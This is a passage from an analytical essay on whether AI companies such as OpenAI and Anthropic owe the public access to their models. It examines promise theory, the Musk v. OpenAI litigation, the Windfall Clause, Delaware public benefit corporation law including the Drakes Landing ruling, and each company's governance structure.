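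The clause commits Anthropic to developing and maintaining AI, but does not mention releasing or selling it. Anthropic would be acting within its purpose if it trained a model and used it only to design medicines. The 2021 wording was slightly more favourable to access, because a model that nobody outside the company can use does little for culture. The later wording gives the company more freedom to put the interests of future people ahead of those of people today. Anthropic could cite it equally well to support restricting Mythos Preview in April 2026 or releasing Fable 5 in June.

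Delaware law determines how far the clause binds Anthropic's directors. The clause is weaker as a promise to the public because Anthropic filed it with a state office rather than addressing it to the public.

### What makes a promise binding

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an influential account of promising in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). People often need to be sure of what others will do, and Scanlon thinks promises bind because nobody could reasonably reject a principle that lets people give each other that assurance.

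Suppose a tenant has a job offer in another city. Before she answers it, she asks her landlord whether he will renew her lease in June. He knows she wants to be certain, so he tells her he will, and both understand that he is saying this to assure her. On Scanlon's account, he must now renew the lease, even if she has not yet turned down the job, unless she releases him or he has some special justification.

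Scanlon also describes weaker duties that arise without a promise. Suppose the landlord only remarks that he will probably renew, then sees that the tenant is about to refuse the job because of it. If he changes his mind, he must take reasonable steps to protect her from loss, which may only require warning her early. If he had promised to renew, he would owe her the lease itself, so a warning would not be enough.

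Scanlon's account has a well-known difficulty. A tenant who thinks her landlord is a liar gains no assurance from his promise, yet most people would say that he still has to keep it. The philosopher Joseph Raz avoids the problem by holding that a promise binds because the speaker communicates an intention to take on an obligation. Companies that the public distrusts may find it hard to promise the public anything on Scanlon's view, but on Raz's view the phrase "we commit to", which OpenAI uses throughout its Charter, supplies much of what a binding promise requires.

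The table applies Scanlon's account to the companies' statements.

| Statement | Who could hold a promise | What they could expect | Who may have relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, 2015 | Donors, staff, other researchers | Published research, shared patents | People who gave money or took a job |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Humanity, other AI developers | AGI used for everyone's benefit, help for a safer project | Staff, perhaps a rival developer |
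| OpenAI's statements, 2026 | The general public | Some form of AI, free or affordable | People who planned around free ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's purpose clause | Stockholders, perhaps staff | Responsible development | People who invested or took a job because of it |

These statements fall short of being promises to the public because there is no straightforward way to check whether AGI benefits all of humanity. People who agree on every fact about a company's conduct could still disagree about whether it had kept its word. The size of the public is not the obstacle. A mayor who tells a town that its library will stay open has promised something to every resident, including those who missed the speech, and the residents can check whether the library is open.

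OpenAI has also reserved the right to change its principles. Altman listed "adaptability" among them and promised to be transparent about when, how and why they change. OpenAI is therefore more firmly committed to announcing a change in its access policy than to providing access.

The people with the best complaints are those who gave something up because of what a company promised. An engineer would have such a complaint, for example, if she took a lower salary in 2016 because OpenAI had told her she could publish her work. OpenAI could reply that its 2018 Charter warned her that publishing would shrink, and that she stayed. That is a fair point about her later years at the company, but it does not make up for the salary she gave up before the Charter.

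### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years, left in 2018 and later started a competing AI company. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, in a federal court in California, alleging that they had taken his charitable gifts and built a business with them. OpenAI (2026) said in a pretrial filing that four of his original 26 claims remained. Musk then dropped his fraud claims, according to AI Law Wiki. That left breach of charitable trust, which means using charitable gifts for something other than their agreed purpose, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else.

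The court had earlier dismissed the claims Musk brought on behalf of the OpenAI nonprofit because he lacked standing, or the legal right, to sue for it. If a co-founder and major donor could not sue in the charity's name, a member of the public relying only on its mission statement is very unlikely to be able to.

Much of the dispute was about whether anyone had made Musk a promise. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company while the case went on. She noted there was no contract or gift agreement, only emails (Courthouse News). The emails were "highly suggestive", but whether the donations had created a charitable trust was a "toss-up" (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025)). By January 2026 she saw "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit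 structure, and let the case go to a jury (Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026)).

Her ruling quoted a private note by Brockman. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," and added that if the founders set up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie." Brockman seems to have understood promising much as Scanlon does, since he worried about leading Musk to expect something that might not happen.

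OpenAI told the jury that Musk had put no restrictions on his gifts and that nobody had committed the organisation to remaining a nonprofit. Its lawyer added that Musk had joined many discussions about creating a for-profit subsidiary before he left (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). This defence is as good in ethics as in law, since Musk can hardly say he was certain OpenAI would never create a for-profit subsidiary if he helped plan one.

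On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether his allegations were true. He had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, according to FindLaw, so the trust claim was in time only if he had learned of the alleged breach after August 2021. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk pointed to 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its cap on profits, while OpenAI pointed to 2019, when it created the for-profit company. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict.

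OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "a substantive one", but it addressed only when Musk knew what OpenAI was doing. Before the jury retired, MLex reported that the verdict form had eight questions (*Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026)). The jurors answered only those about time limits. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026)).

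The verdict left open whether Musk's gifts created a trust, what its terms were, and whether OpenAI broke them. It also did not settle the moral question, because an obligation can remain after the deadline for suing has passed.

A complete victory for Musk would have done little for public access. He wanted up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. His complaint most relevant to access was that OpenAI had abandoned an aim of making its technology open source, meaning free for anyone to use and modify. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman said OpenAI had publicly removed that aim from its certificate in 2022. Neither claim that reached the jury was about whether the mission entitles an ordinary person to use a model.

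### "Benefits everyone" and "is available to everyone"

A company can share a model's benefits without giving the public access to it. Access also doesn't guarantee a benefit, since a translator who has lost her job to a model may have full use of it and still be worse off than before it existed.

People often use "democratising" AI to mean both widening access to it and distributing the wealth it creates. *Democratising AI* (2023) separates several meanings, including wider use of AI, a say in how society governs it, and a share of the profits. Altman's principle of democratisation covers use and governance. He treats shared prosperity separately, suggesting that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can benefit from the value AI creates. OpenAI thus takes responsibility for access and leaves much of the distribution of wealth to governments.

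OpenAI's mission, as stated in its Charter and both of its 2026 statements of principle, is to benefit humanity. If access is only a means to that end, the company should provide it when it helps humanity and withhold it when it does not. A hospital that OpenAI turned away would then have to show that giving it the model would do more good than harm, which it could have argued without any mission statement.

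Altman and Pachocki come close to a more demanding view when they write that a good future is one in which many people "build, benefit, and hold power". If holding power is part of the benefit, a company that kept its models and sent everyone generous payments would fail in its mission, because the recipients would depend on its goodwill. This is the best argument for reading a right of access into OpenAI's mission, but it rests on one blog post, in which Altman and Pachocki also call for international coordination that could slow frontier development when necessary.

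### Sharing the proceeds

A company that wanted to benefit everyone without giving everyone its models could share the money it earns from them. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on a company's annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

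| Profit as a share of gross world product | Portion of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion:

- The first $268 billion of profit is below the threshold, so the company donates none of it.
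- The next $2,412 billion falls in the 1% band and yields $24.12 billion.
- The remaining $2,320 billion falls in the 20% band and yields $464 billion.

The company would donate $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits. Companies with more familiar levels of profit would owe very little under the clause. If gross world product were $120 trillion, a company with profits of $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion, and one with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing.

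Companies might sign the Windfall Clause early, while its expected cost is low. For a company with perhaps a 1% chance of ever making enormous profits, that cost is in the range of large corporate donations. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options, which a board can reasonably grant when they are worth little, even if they are later worth billions. They think American corporate law would allow the clause for the same reason. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2019 because the leading companies are more likely to make enormous profits, which raises the expected cost of signing.

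One objection is that governments should tax the profits instead and let voters decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. But a single company can sign a clause without waiting for legislation, and the money can cross borders, whereas American taxes on an American company would probably do nothing for a herder in Chad. A weakness of the clause is that companies might use accounting tricks to stay below its thresholds, which careful drafting could limit but not rule out.

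The clause is a much better promise than a mission statement because it specifies a sum, a trigger and who must pay, so people could tell whether the company had kept it. It is vague about who receives the money, since O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of distributors and their priorities to later work. *Democratising AI* treats such payments partly as compensation for the human labour and creativity behind the models, which connects them to the argument from contribution.

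A company can also give stock, as Anthropic has pledged to do for a public benefit fund. Stock has value long before profits reach a thousandth of gross world product. If a company worth $1 trillion gave a fund 2% of its shares, the fund would hold $20 billion at once, whereas the windfall clause might yield nothing for decades. But the fund's wealth would rise and fall with the company's share price, so its trustees would have a financial reason to dislike anything that hurt the company, including rules that would help the people the fund exists to serve.

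### Access as a business plan

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* argues that OpenAI's principles also serve to justify its business decisions. Altman's own writing gives this some support. He writes that OpenAI does things that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small and building data centres all over the world. He explains them by OpenAI's belief in universal prosperity, though a company that cared only about dominating its market might do the same things.

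The Decoder also points out that Altman presents a choice between a future where a few companies hold power and one where the public holds it, without mentioning a market with many competing suppliers. If decentralisation only means that everybody has an account, OpenAI can supply all the accounts and remain at the centre, and an account does not protect its holder against domination in Pettit's sense.

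OpenAI's defenders can reply that mixed motives do not cancel a commitment. A baker who promises a village fresh bread every morning because he expects to profit still has to bake it. The villagers may even trust him more because he has his own reason to keep his word.

The reply is correct, but it works best for promises as definite as the baker's. A company that makes a vague commitment also decides what the commitment means, and it will be tempted to choose the most profitable meaning. OpenAI's record of selling access is therefore weak evidence that it takes the commitment seriously, since any software company would do the same. Giving ChatGPT to people who will never pay for it is better evidence, although free users can also attract investors and keep rivals out. The automated AI researcher would be a much harder test, because OpenAI might earn more by keeping it for internal use than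 by selling it.

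## What public benefit corporation law requires

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), as is OpenAI's for-profit company, so Delaware law governs what their directors must do about the public benefits in their charters. The rules are in eight short sections of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. Delaware created the form in 2013. According to the law firm Weil, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs now trade on public markets or plan to do so soon. Few of them resemble an AI developer. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) mentions the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, both much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

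### Naming a public benefit

Under § 362, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter and aim to operate in a responsible and sustainable way. The statute defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on some category of people, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders.

Each company chooses its own public benefit, which can be as narrow as helping foreign students pay for an American degree or as broad as Anthropic's "long-term benefit of humanity". A company could commit in its charter to making its most capable models available to the public. But because reducing harm also counts as a public benefit, a company with a broad purpose can serve that purpose by keeping a dangerous model off the market.

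The law firm Cooley advises PBCs to define their public benefit precisely, reasoning that directors can balance only interests they have identified. A company may still prefer a vague definition because it gives directors more freedom.

### The balancing duty compared with an ordinary corporation's duties

Under § 365(a), directors must balance three interests when managing the company, namely stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. The statute does not rank or weight them.

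A frontier developer's conduct affects many people who never buy its product, such as a translator who loses work to a model or a patient in a hospital that criminals use the model to attack. The directors have to consider these people even if the charter never mentions them.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may also consider translators and patients, but only as a means of benefiting stockholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) quotes the usual standard from a 2024 decision in a suit against Meta's directors. Under that standard, directors must "seek to maximize the value of the corporation over the long-term" for the stockholders' benefit.

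Directors of an ordinary corporation have a lot of discretion because they can justify a decision by its long-term benefit to stockholders. They can delay a risky model because a scandal would hurt sales, or give a model to schools for free because students may later become customers, and judges rarely second-guess such decisions. Ordinary corporations and PBCs differ most when directors expect a decision to leave stockholders poorer even in the long run. A PBC's board can defend that decision openly, while an ordinary board would struggle to justify it.

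| | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of directors' decisions | Long-term value for stockholders | A balance of stockholders' money, affected people's interests and the stated benefit |
| Other people's interests | Count if serving them helps stockholders | Count in their own right |
| Sale of control | Best price reasonably available | Price weighed against the other interests |
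| Report on public benefit | None | To stockholders, at least every two years |
| Duty to members of the public under this body of law | None | None |

### A duty about the public, owed to stockholders

The last row of the table follows from the first half of § 365(b). Under it, PBC status gives directors no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the stated benefit, or on account of interests that the company's conduct materially affects. A person's interest in the long-term benefit of humanity, which everyone shares, therefore gives them no claim against Anthropic's directors.

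PBC directors have a duty that concerns the public, but they owe it to the company and its stockholders. Similarly, a gardener hired by a man to look after his neighbour's roses owes that duty to the man, not the neighbour. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, but this statute gives a PBC's directors no such duty.

The limit applies only to duties that would come from PBC status. Customers can still enforce their contracts, and regulators can still enforce safety laws.

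A sensible reason for the limit is that the people affected by a decision can want opposite things. One hospital may want a model released so that it can find the flaws in its software, while another wants the model withheld until it has repaired its own. If directors owed a duty to both, one could sue whatever the directors decided. A critic could answer that courts routinely deal with conflicting claims, and that legislators could let a public official sue on everyone's behalf.

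The second half of § 365(b) protects directors from stockholders as well. When a decision involves the balancing duty, the law treats a director as having met her duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision satisfies three conditions:

- She was informed.
- She was disinterested, meaning that she had no conflict of interest.
- The decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

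Lawyers call a provision like this a safe harbour. It does not require the directors to have struck a good balance.

Section 365(c) adds that owning the company's stock does not alone create a conflict of interest for a director making balancing decisions, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director with $50 million in shares can therefore vote on whether to sell a profitable model and still count as disinterested, even though the stockholder interests she must weigh include her own.

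The same section makes it unlikely that directors will have to pay damages. Delaware companies can use their charters to shield directors from damages for mistakes, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under § 365(c), if a director without a conflict of interest fails to meet the balancing requirement, that failure doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says so. A board could therefore neglect the public benefit for years, lose in court, and still owe no damages. A company could change this rule in its charter to hold its directors more tightly to its mission.

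### What a PBC must report

Under § 366, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

The board chooses the objectives and the standards. A frontier developer could count the people who use its models, the software flaws its partners repaired before a release, or the months between internal deployment and general release. A company that withheld its best model from general release for a year might do well on the first two measures and badly on the third, but § 366 does not require the board to use the third.

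The law also does not require the company to publish the statement, use an outside standard or hire an outside assessor, although its charter or bylaws may. The lack of a publication requirement matters less for a listed company, because its statement goes to so many stockholders that it would be hard to keep private. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, warns boards to treat the statement as a legal obligation, not marketing.

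A stock listing may lead a company to disclose more than § 366 does. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that public companies answer investors' questions partly because securities law requires it and partly because they want investors' trust. But investors will ask mostly about what affects the share price. They would be interested in a strong unreleased model, but also in keeping it secret from competitors.

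### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

On 29 July 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery issued the first court ruling on the duties of PBC directors, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. MPower's loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise the money by selling stock. The day before the deadline, two investment funds offered it $20 million. The funds already held about $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and one of them, Tilden Park, had two representatives on the board. In return for the new money, they wanted the right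 to convert their debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, about a seventh of what investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would give the funds about 85% of the company and reduce another shareholder's 10% stake to about 2%.

The board approved the outline of the deal, in a decision in which Tilden Park's representatives did not take part, and then appointed a committee of three independent directors. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and invited other offers. Holders of more than half the stock objected and demanded a stockholder vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyers had also recommended. The committee approved the deal without that vote. Stockholders with about 30% of MPower then sued the committee's members, mainly for not looking hard enough for a better offer, and sued the funds for helping them.

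Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to get stockholders the best price reasonably available, a rule from a 1986 case involving Revlon. Cook held that this rule cannot govern PBC directors, because they cannot make price their primary objective while also balancing it against two other interests.

The Revlon case also affects how closely judges examine a sale. They defer to the board on ordinary business decisions, but when control changes hands they ask whether the directors acted reasonably, since directors may be tempted to favour a buyer who will treat them well. Cook thought this closer examination might still apply to PBCs in an altered form, which he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", where a judge would ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether that test applies, because the safe harbour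 in § 365(b) was enough to dismiss the case.

To get past the safe harbour, the stockholders had to allege facts suggesting that the committee had failed one of the safe harbour's conditions. They had conceded that the committee's members were disinterested. They had also conceded that they could not show gross negligence, which the more deferential reading of "informed" would have required. On the third condition, Cook read the phrase about sound judgment as a test for waste. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that this "extreme and rarely satisfied" standard is met only if a company received essentially nothing in exchange. MPower had received cash it urgently needed.

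Cook also considered the stricter reading of "informed" and suggested that stockholders would have to allege that the directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests. MPower's stockholders had complained only about the search for a better price. Morrison Foerster points out that, taken literally, this reasoning might let a director defeat a claim by showing that he had considered any one of the three, although the firm advises boards not to rely on it. A stockholder who thought an AI company had ignored its mission would then face an almost impossible task, because she would also have to allege that the directors were uninformed about money, the subject boards usually know best.

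The claim against the funds failed too, because the law treated the committee's members as having met their duties. By the same reasoning, stockholders would find it hard to sue an investor for pressing an AI company into releasing a model early if the board's decision satisfied § 365(b).

Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the ruling. The complaint was weak, an appeal could change the result, and Cook left open what "informed" means. For anyone interested in AI, a larger gap is that Cook did not decide what happens when stockholders accuse a PBC's board of sacrificing the mission for money. That question didn't arise because the stockholders wanted a better price, not more help for students.

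### Release now or wait three months

A hypothetical case illustrates how the statute would probably apply to a decision about releasing a model. A listed PBC whose charter names the benefit of humanity has finished a model that would bring in $2 billion a month. Tests show that the model is excellent at finding flaws in hospital software and that its safeguards stop most but not all misuse. The board can release it today or wait three months while software makers fix the flaws. Waiting would permanently cost the company $6 billion in sales.

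Suppose the board votes to wait. Before voting, the directors read the safety team's report, question the finance staff about the $6 billion, and hear from people who run hospital computer systems. One director also runs a data-centre company that would earn fees from an early release, so that director leaves the room. The others all own stock, which is not in itself a conflict under the statute. The decision would also not count as waste, because the company gets a safer launch, a lower risk of lawsuits and some progress towards its stated benefit. A stockholder who sued over the lost $6 billion would probably lose.

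Now suppose that the same directors, after reading the same report and hearing the same people, vote to release the model at once. They reason that millions of users will benefit, that the safeguards will stop most criminals, and that the revenue will pay for safety research. This decision is just as informed and disinterested, and $6 billion is a substantial sum. A stockholder who sued on behalf of the mission would probably lose too.

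The board could lose its protection if it approved the release in a ten-minute call without opening the safety report, or if the director with the data-centre company hid her interest and voted. Because these are faults in how the board decided, it could meet again, read the report, exclude that director, and lawfully reach the same result. Law firms therefore advise boards to keep good records. Wachtell Lipton (2026), for instance, warns that choosing the PBC form is "not a free pass" and says directors should clearly record that they considered the relevant interests.

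The result would probably be the same if the board decided never to sell the model and to use it only for the company's own research. The company would lose the sales but gain a research tool, so the decision would not be waste. PBC law therefore does little to stop a company from keeping a model for internal use instead of releasing it generally.

An ordinary corporation's board could also wait three months, but it would have to give a different reason, such as that an attack on hospitals would damage the company's reputation and cost it more than $6 billion over time. A PBC's board could write in its minutes that stockholders would never recover the money and that hospitals mattered more, while an ordinary board that wrote this would risk a lawsuit.

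### Who can afford to sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and § 367 requires them to hold a minimum stake. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, they must together own either 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) set the offer price at $83 a share, so the calculation is:

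**$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4**

Stockholders would therefore need 24,097 shares to meet the $2 million test. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares in the offering. Two percent of those would be 22.54 million shares, worth about $1.87 billion, and the 2% test would require even more because the offering covered only part of the company's stock.

Before the listing, only the 2% test applied. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 2% stake was worth roughly $19 billion. Going public cut the value of the stake needed to sue by a factor of nearly 10,000.

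The number of shares needed falls as the price rises, from 40,000 at $50 a share to 16,667 at $120. Stockholders have to meet the threshold on the day they sue, so a group that owned exactly 24,097 shares would fall short if the price dropped to $82 before then. They can combine their holdings. At the offer price, 241 people who each spent $8,300 on 100 shares would qualify together.

This is within reach of a pension fund, a charitable foundation or a well-organised group of critics. They would still have to meet the other rules for stockholder suits. For example, to sue on the company's behalf, they would generally need to have owned stock when the board made the decision they were challenging.

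A hospital that owned $2 million of Anthropic stock could sue in this way if the company refused it access to Mythos. But it would be suing as an investor, and its need for the model would matter only as evidence that the directors had failed to balance the interests the law requires them to consider. Even if the hospital won, a judge would be more likely to make the board reconsider than to order the company to provide the model.

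The right to sue also favours the stockholders' interest over the other two that directors must weigh, because only stockholders can go to court over how the board balances them. Some investors do care about the mission, but they have a financial reason to sue only when they think the board has given up too much profit.

### Whether permission is enough

The PBC form thus permits directors to sacrifice profit for the public, but it seldom compels them to, and it gives the public no legal claim to a model. Many critics think this is too little. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic as having "outsized discretion". In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Lévesque (2026) finds that corporate structure alone does not keep the companies to their missions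 in practice, and that structures meant to balance commerce with wider responsibilities give way under financial pressure.

Defenders of the form reply that permission is valuable precisely when investors apply that pressure. Anthropic's founders believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They wanted a form that allowed profits without requiring the board to put profits first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the balancing duty on its opening pages, so a stockholder who bought at $83 has little basis for claiming that he expected an ordinary company.

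Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. In Gadinis's view, they would still have breached their duties by refusing the offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have considered more than the price.

Suppose a frontier developer's board has decided to sell control and receives two bids. One buyer offers $100 a share and plans to stop selling the models and use them only in its own businesses. The other offers $90 and will keep them on general release. An ordinary corporation's board would have to favour the higher bid. After *Drakes Landing*, a PBC's board could probably accept $90, which would cost stockholders $10 billion if there were a billion shares. Lawyers call this freedom to accept a lower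 bid a "sweet pill", a milder version of the poison pill that companies use against unwanted buyers.

This is a good reply to the claim that the form is only for show. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that an informed and disinterested PBC board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which advised Anthropic on its share offering, but other law firms read the decision similarly.

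The reply does not help someone who objects that the board chose profit. The directors in the last example could just as well take the $100, and the models would disappear from the market. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition from less guarded Chinese models would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their safeguards. Either company could weaken its safeguards to keep customers, and the statute would probably protect that decision too.

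Fan and Nguyen, two American law professors, propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. This would make particular directors responsible for asking what a model might do before the company uses or sells it. It would not help people who want access to the model, and it might make them wait longer.

Investors can also press a board without suing. They can sell their shares, refuse to fund the next data centre, or try to replace the directors. Since 2020, Delaware has not required a supermajority of stockholders to approve a PBC's conversion into an ordinary corporation. Unless the charter sets a higher bar, a board and a bare majority of the votes can therefore end the balancing duty, and with it the protection that the PBC form gives a reluctant seller or a cautious board.

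## Who inside each company can put the mission above profit

The balancing duty leaves directors free to favour either profit or the mission, so it matters a great deal who can choose and remove them. At most listed companies, stockholders do both. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a body with a public purpose chooses most or all of the board, and outside investors have little power to prevent this.

### Anthropic's share classes

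Anthropic set out five classes of common stock in the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026, ahead of its share sale.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
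| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the general vote fills the other three. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they decide those three seats. According to the filing, Class A holders' votes will usually not affect the result of a stockholder vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company but have no general vote. They may have leverage through their supply contracts, though Zinner notes that the existence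 of such rights does not show that anyone has used them to press Anthropic.

The founders can therefore delay a profitable model without fear that investors will replace them. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes were intended as protection from outside shareholders. The founders still have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and would keep about $4 billion after giving away the 80% that each has pledged. But their control does not depend on those shares, and it ends only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

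### What the Trust could do about a release

The Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They cannot order a release or a delay themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy.

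The trustees can, however, choose directors who would give the order. Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to launch a model in two weeks and the trustees think it too dangerous. They could ask their four directors to vote for a delay, and replace any who refused. Four votes out of seven are normally enough. Until a recent change to the charter, some matters listed in an unpublished agreement needed either 61% of the directors, meaning at least five of the seven, or the consent of a director elected by investors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the version in force in October no longer contained this rule.

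All this takes time, and the trustees can't begin until they learn of the launch. Anthropic must notify them before certain major actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model, but launching a model is different from transferring it.

Under its original terms, a supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). The lawyers who advised on the Trust called it a failsafe and said that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic did not disclose how large the majority had to be.

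Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The employees' share of that power presumably comes from their Class E stock. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the Trust, which once looked like protection for investors, now mainly serves Anthropic's leaders and staff. In the example, the trustees could impose a delay even if investors hated it, but the founders and most of the staff could together block it.

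Outsiders have had trouble working out which directors represent the Trust. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, among the directors the Trust had appointed by April 2026. In October, loops inferred that common stockholders had elected her and that the Trust had chosen Chris Liddell instead. This matters because a co-founder in one of the Trust's seats would be a poor check on the other founders.

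### The dismissal of Sam Altman

When OpenAI's directors tried to use their power in 2023, they had more of it than Anthropic's trustees. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit company outright and chose its own successors. Investors had received a notice advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission came before any duty to make a profit.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive and director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Press reports attributed the decision partly to fears that he was selling products too quickly and partly to personal conflicts. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, so they had no chance to use whatever legal power they had to delay it.

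Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company and heard of the dismissal minutes beforehand. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the dismissal as a director, also signed.

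The board gave in on 22 November. Altman came back as chief executive, and every director except Adam D'Angelo left. The directors lost because the staff could leave and a rich company was ready to hire them, even though no court or investor had taken away the directors' right to choose who ran OpenAI.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over the nonprofit and had to approve the change. After discussions with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

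The restructuring took effect that October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, with a right to more shares if the company's value reached a set level. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can dismiss any of them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation picks the replacements. The Foundation can also veto some major transactions and any change to the company's stated public benefit.

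The attorneys general attached conditions. Fried and Reiter describe those that bear most directly on releases:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even of a model that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company.
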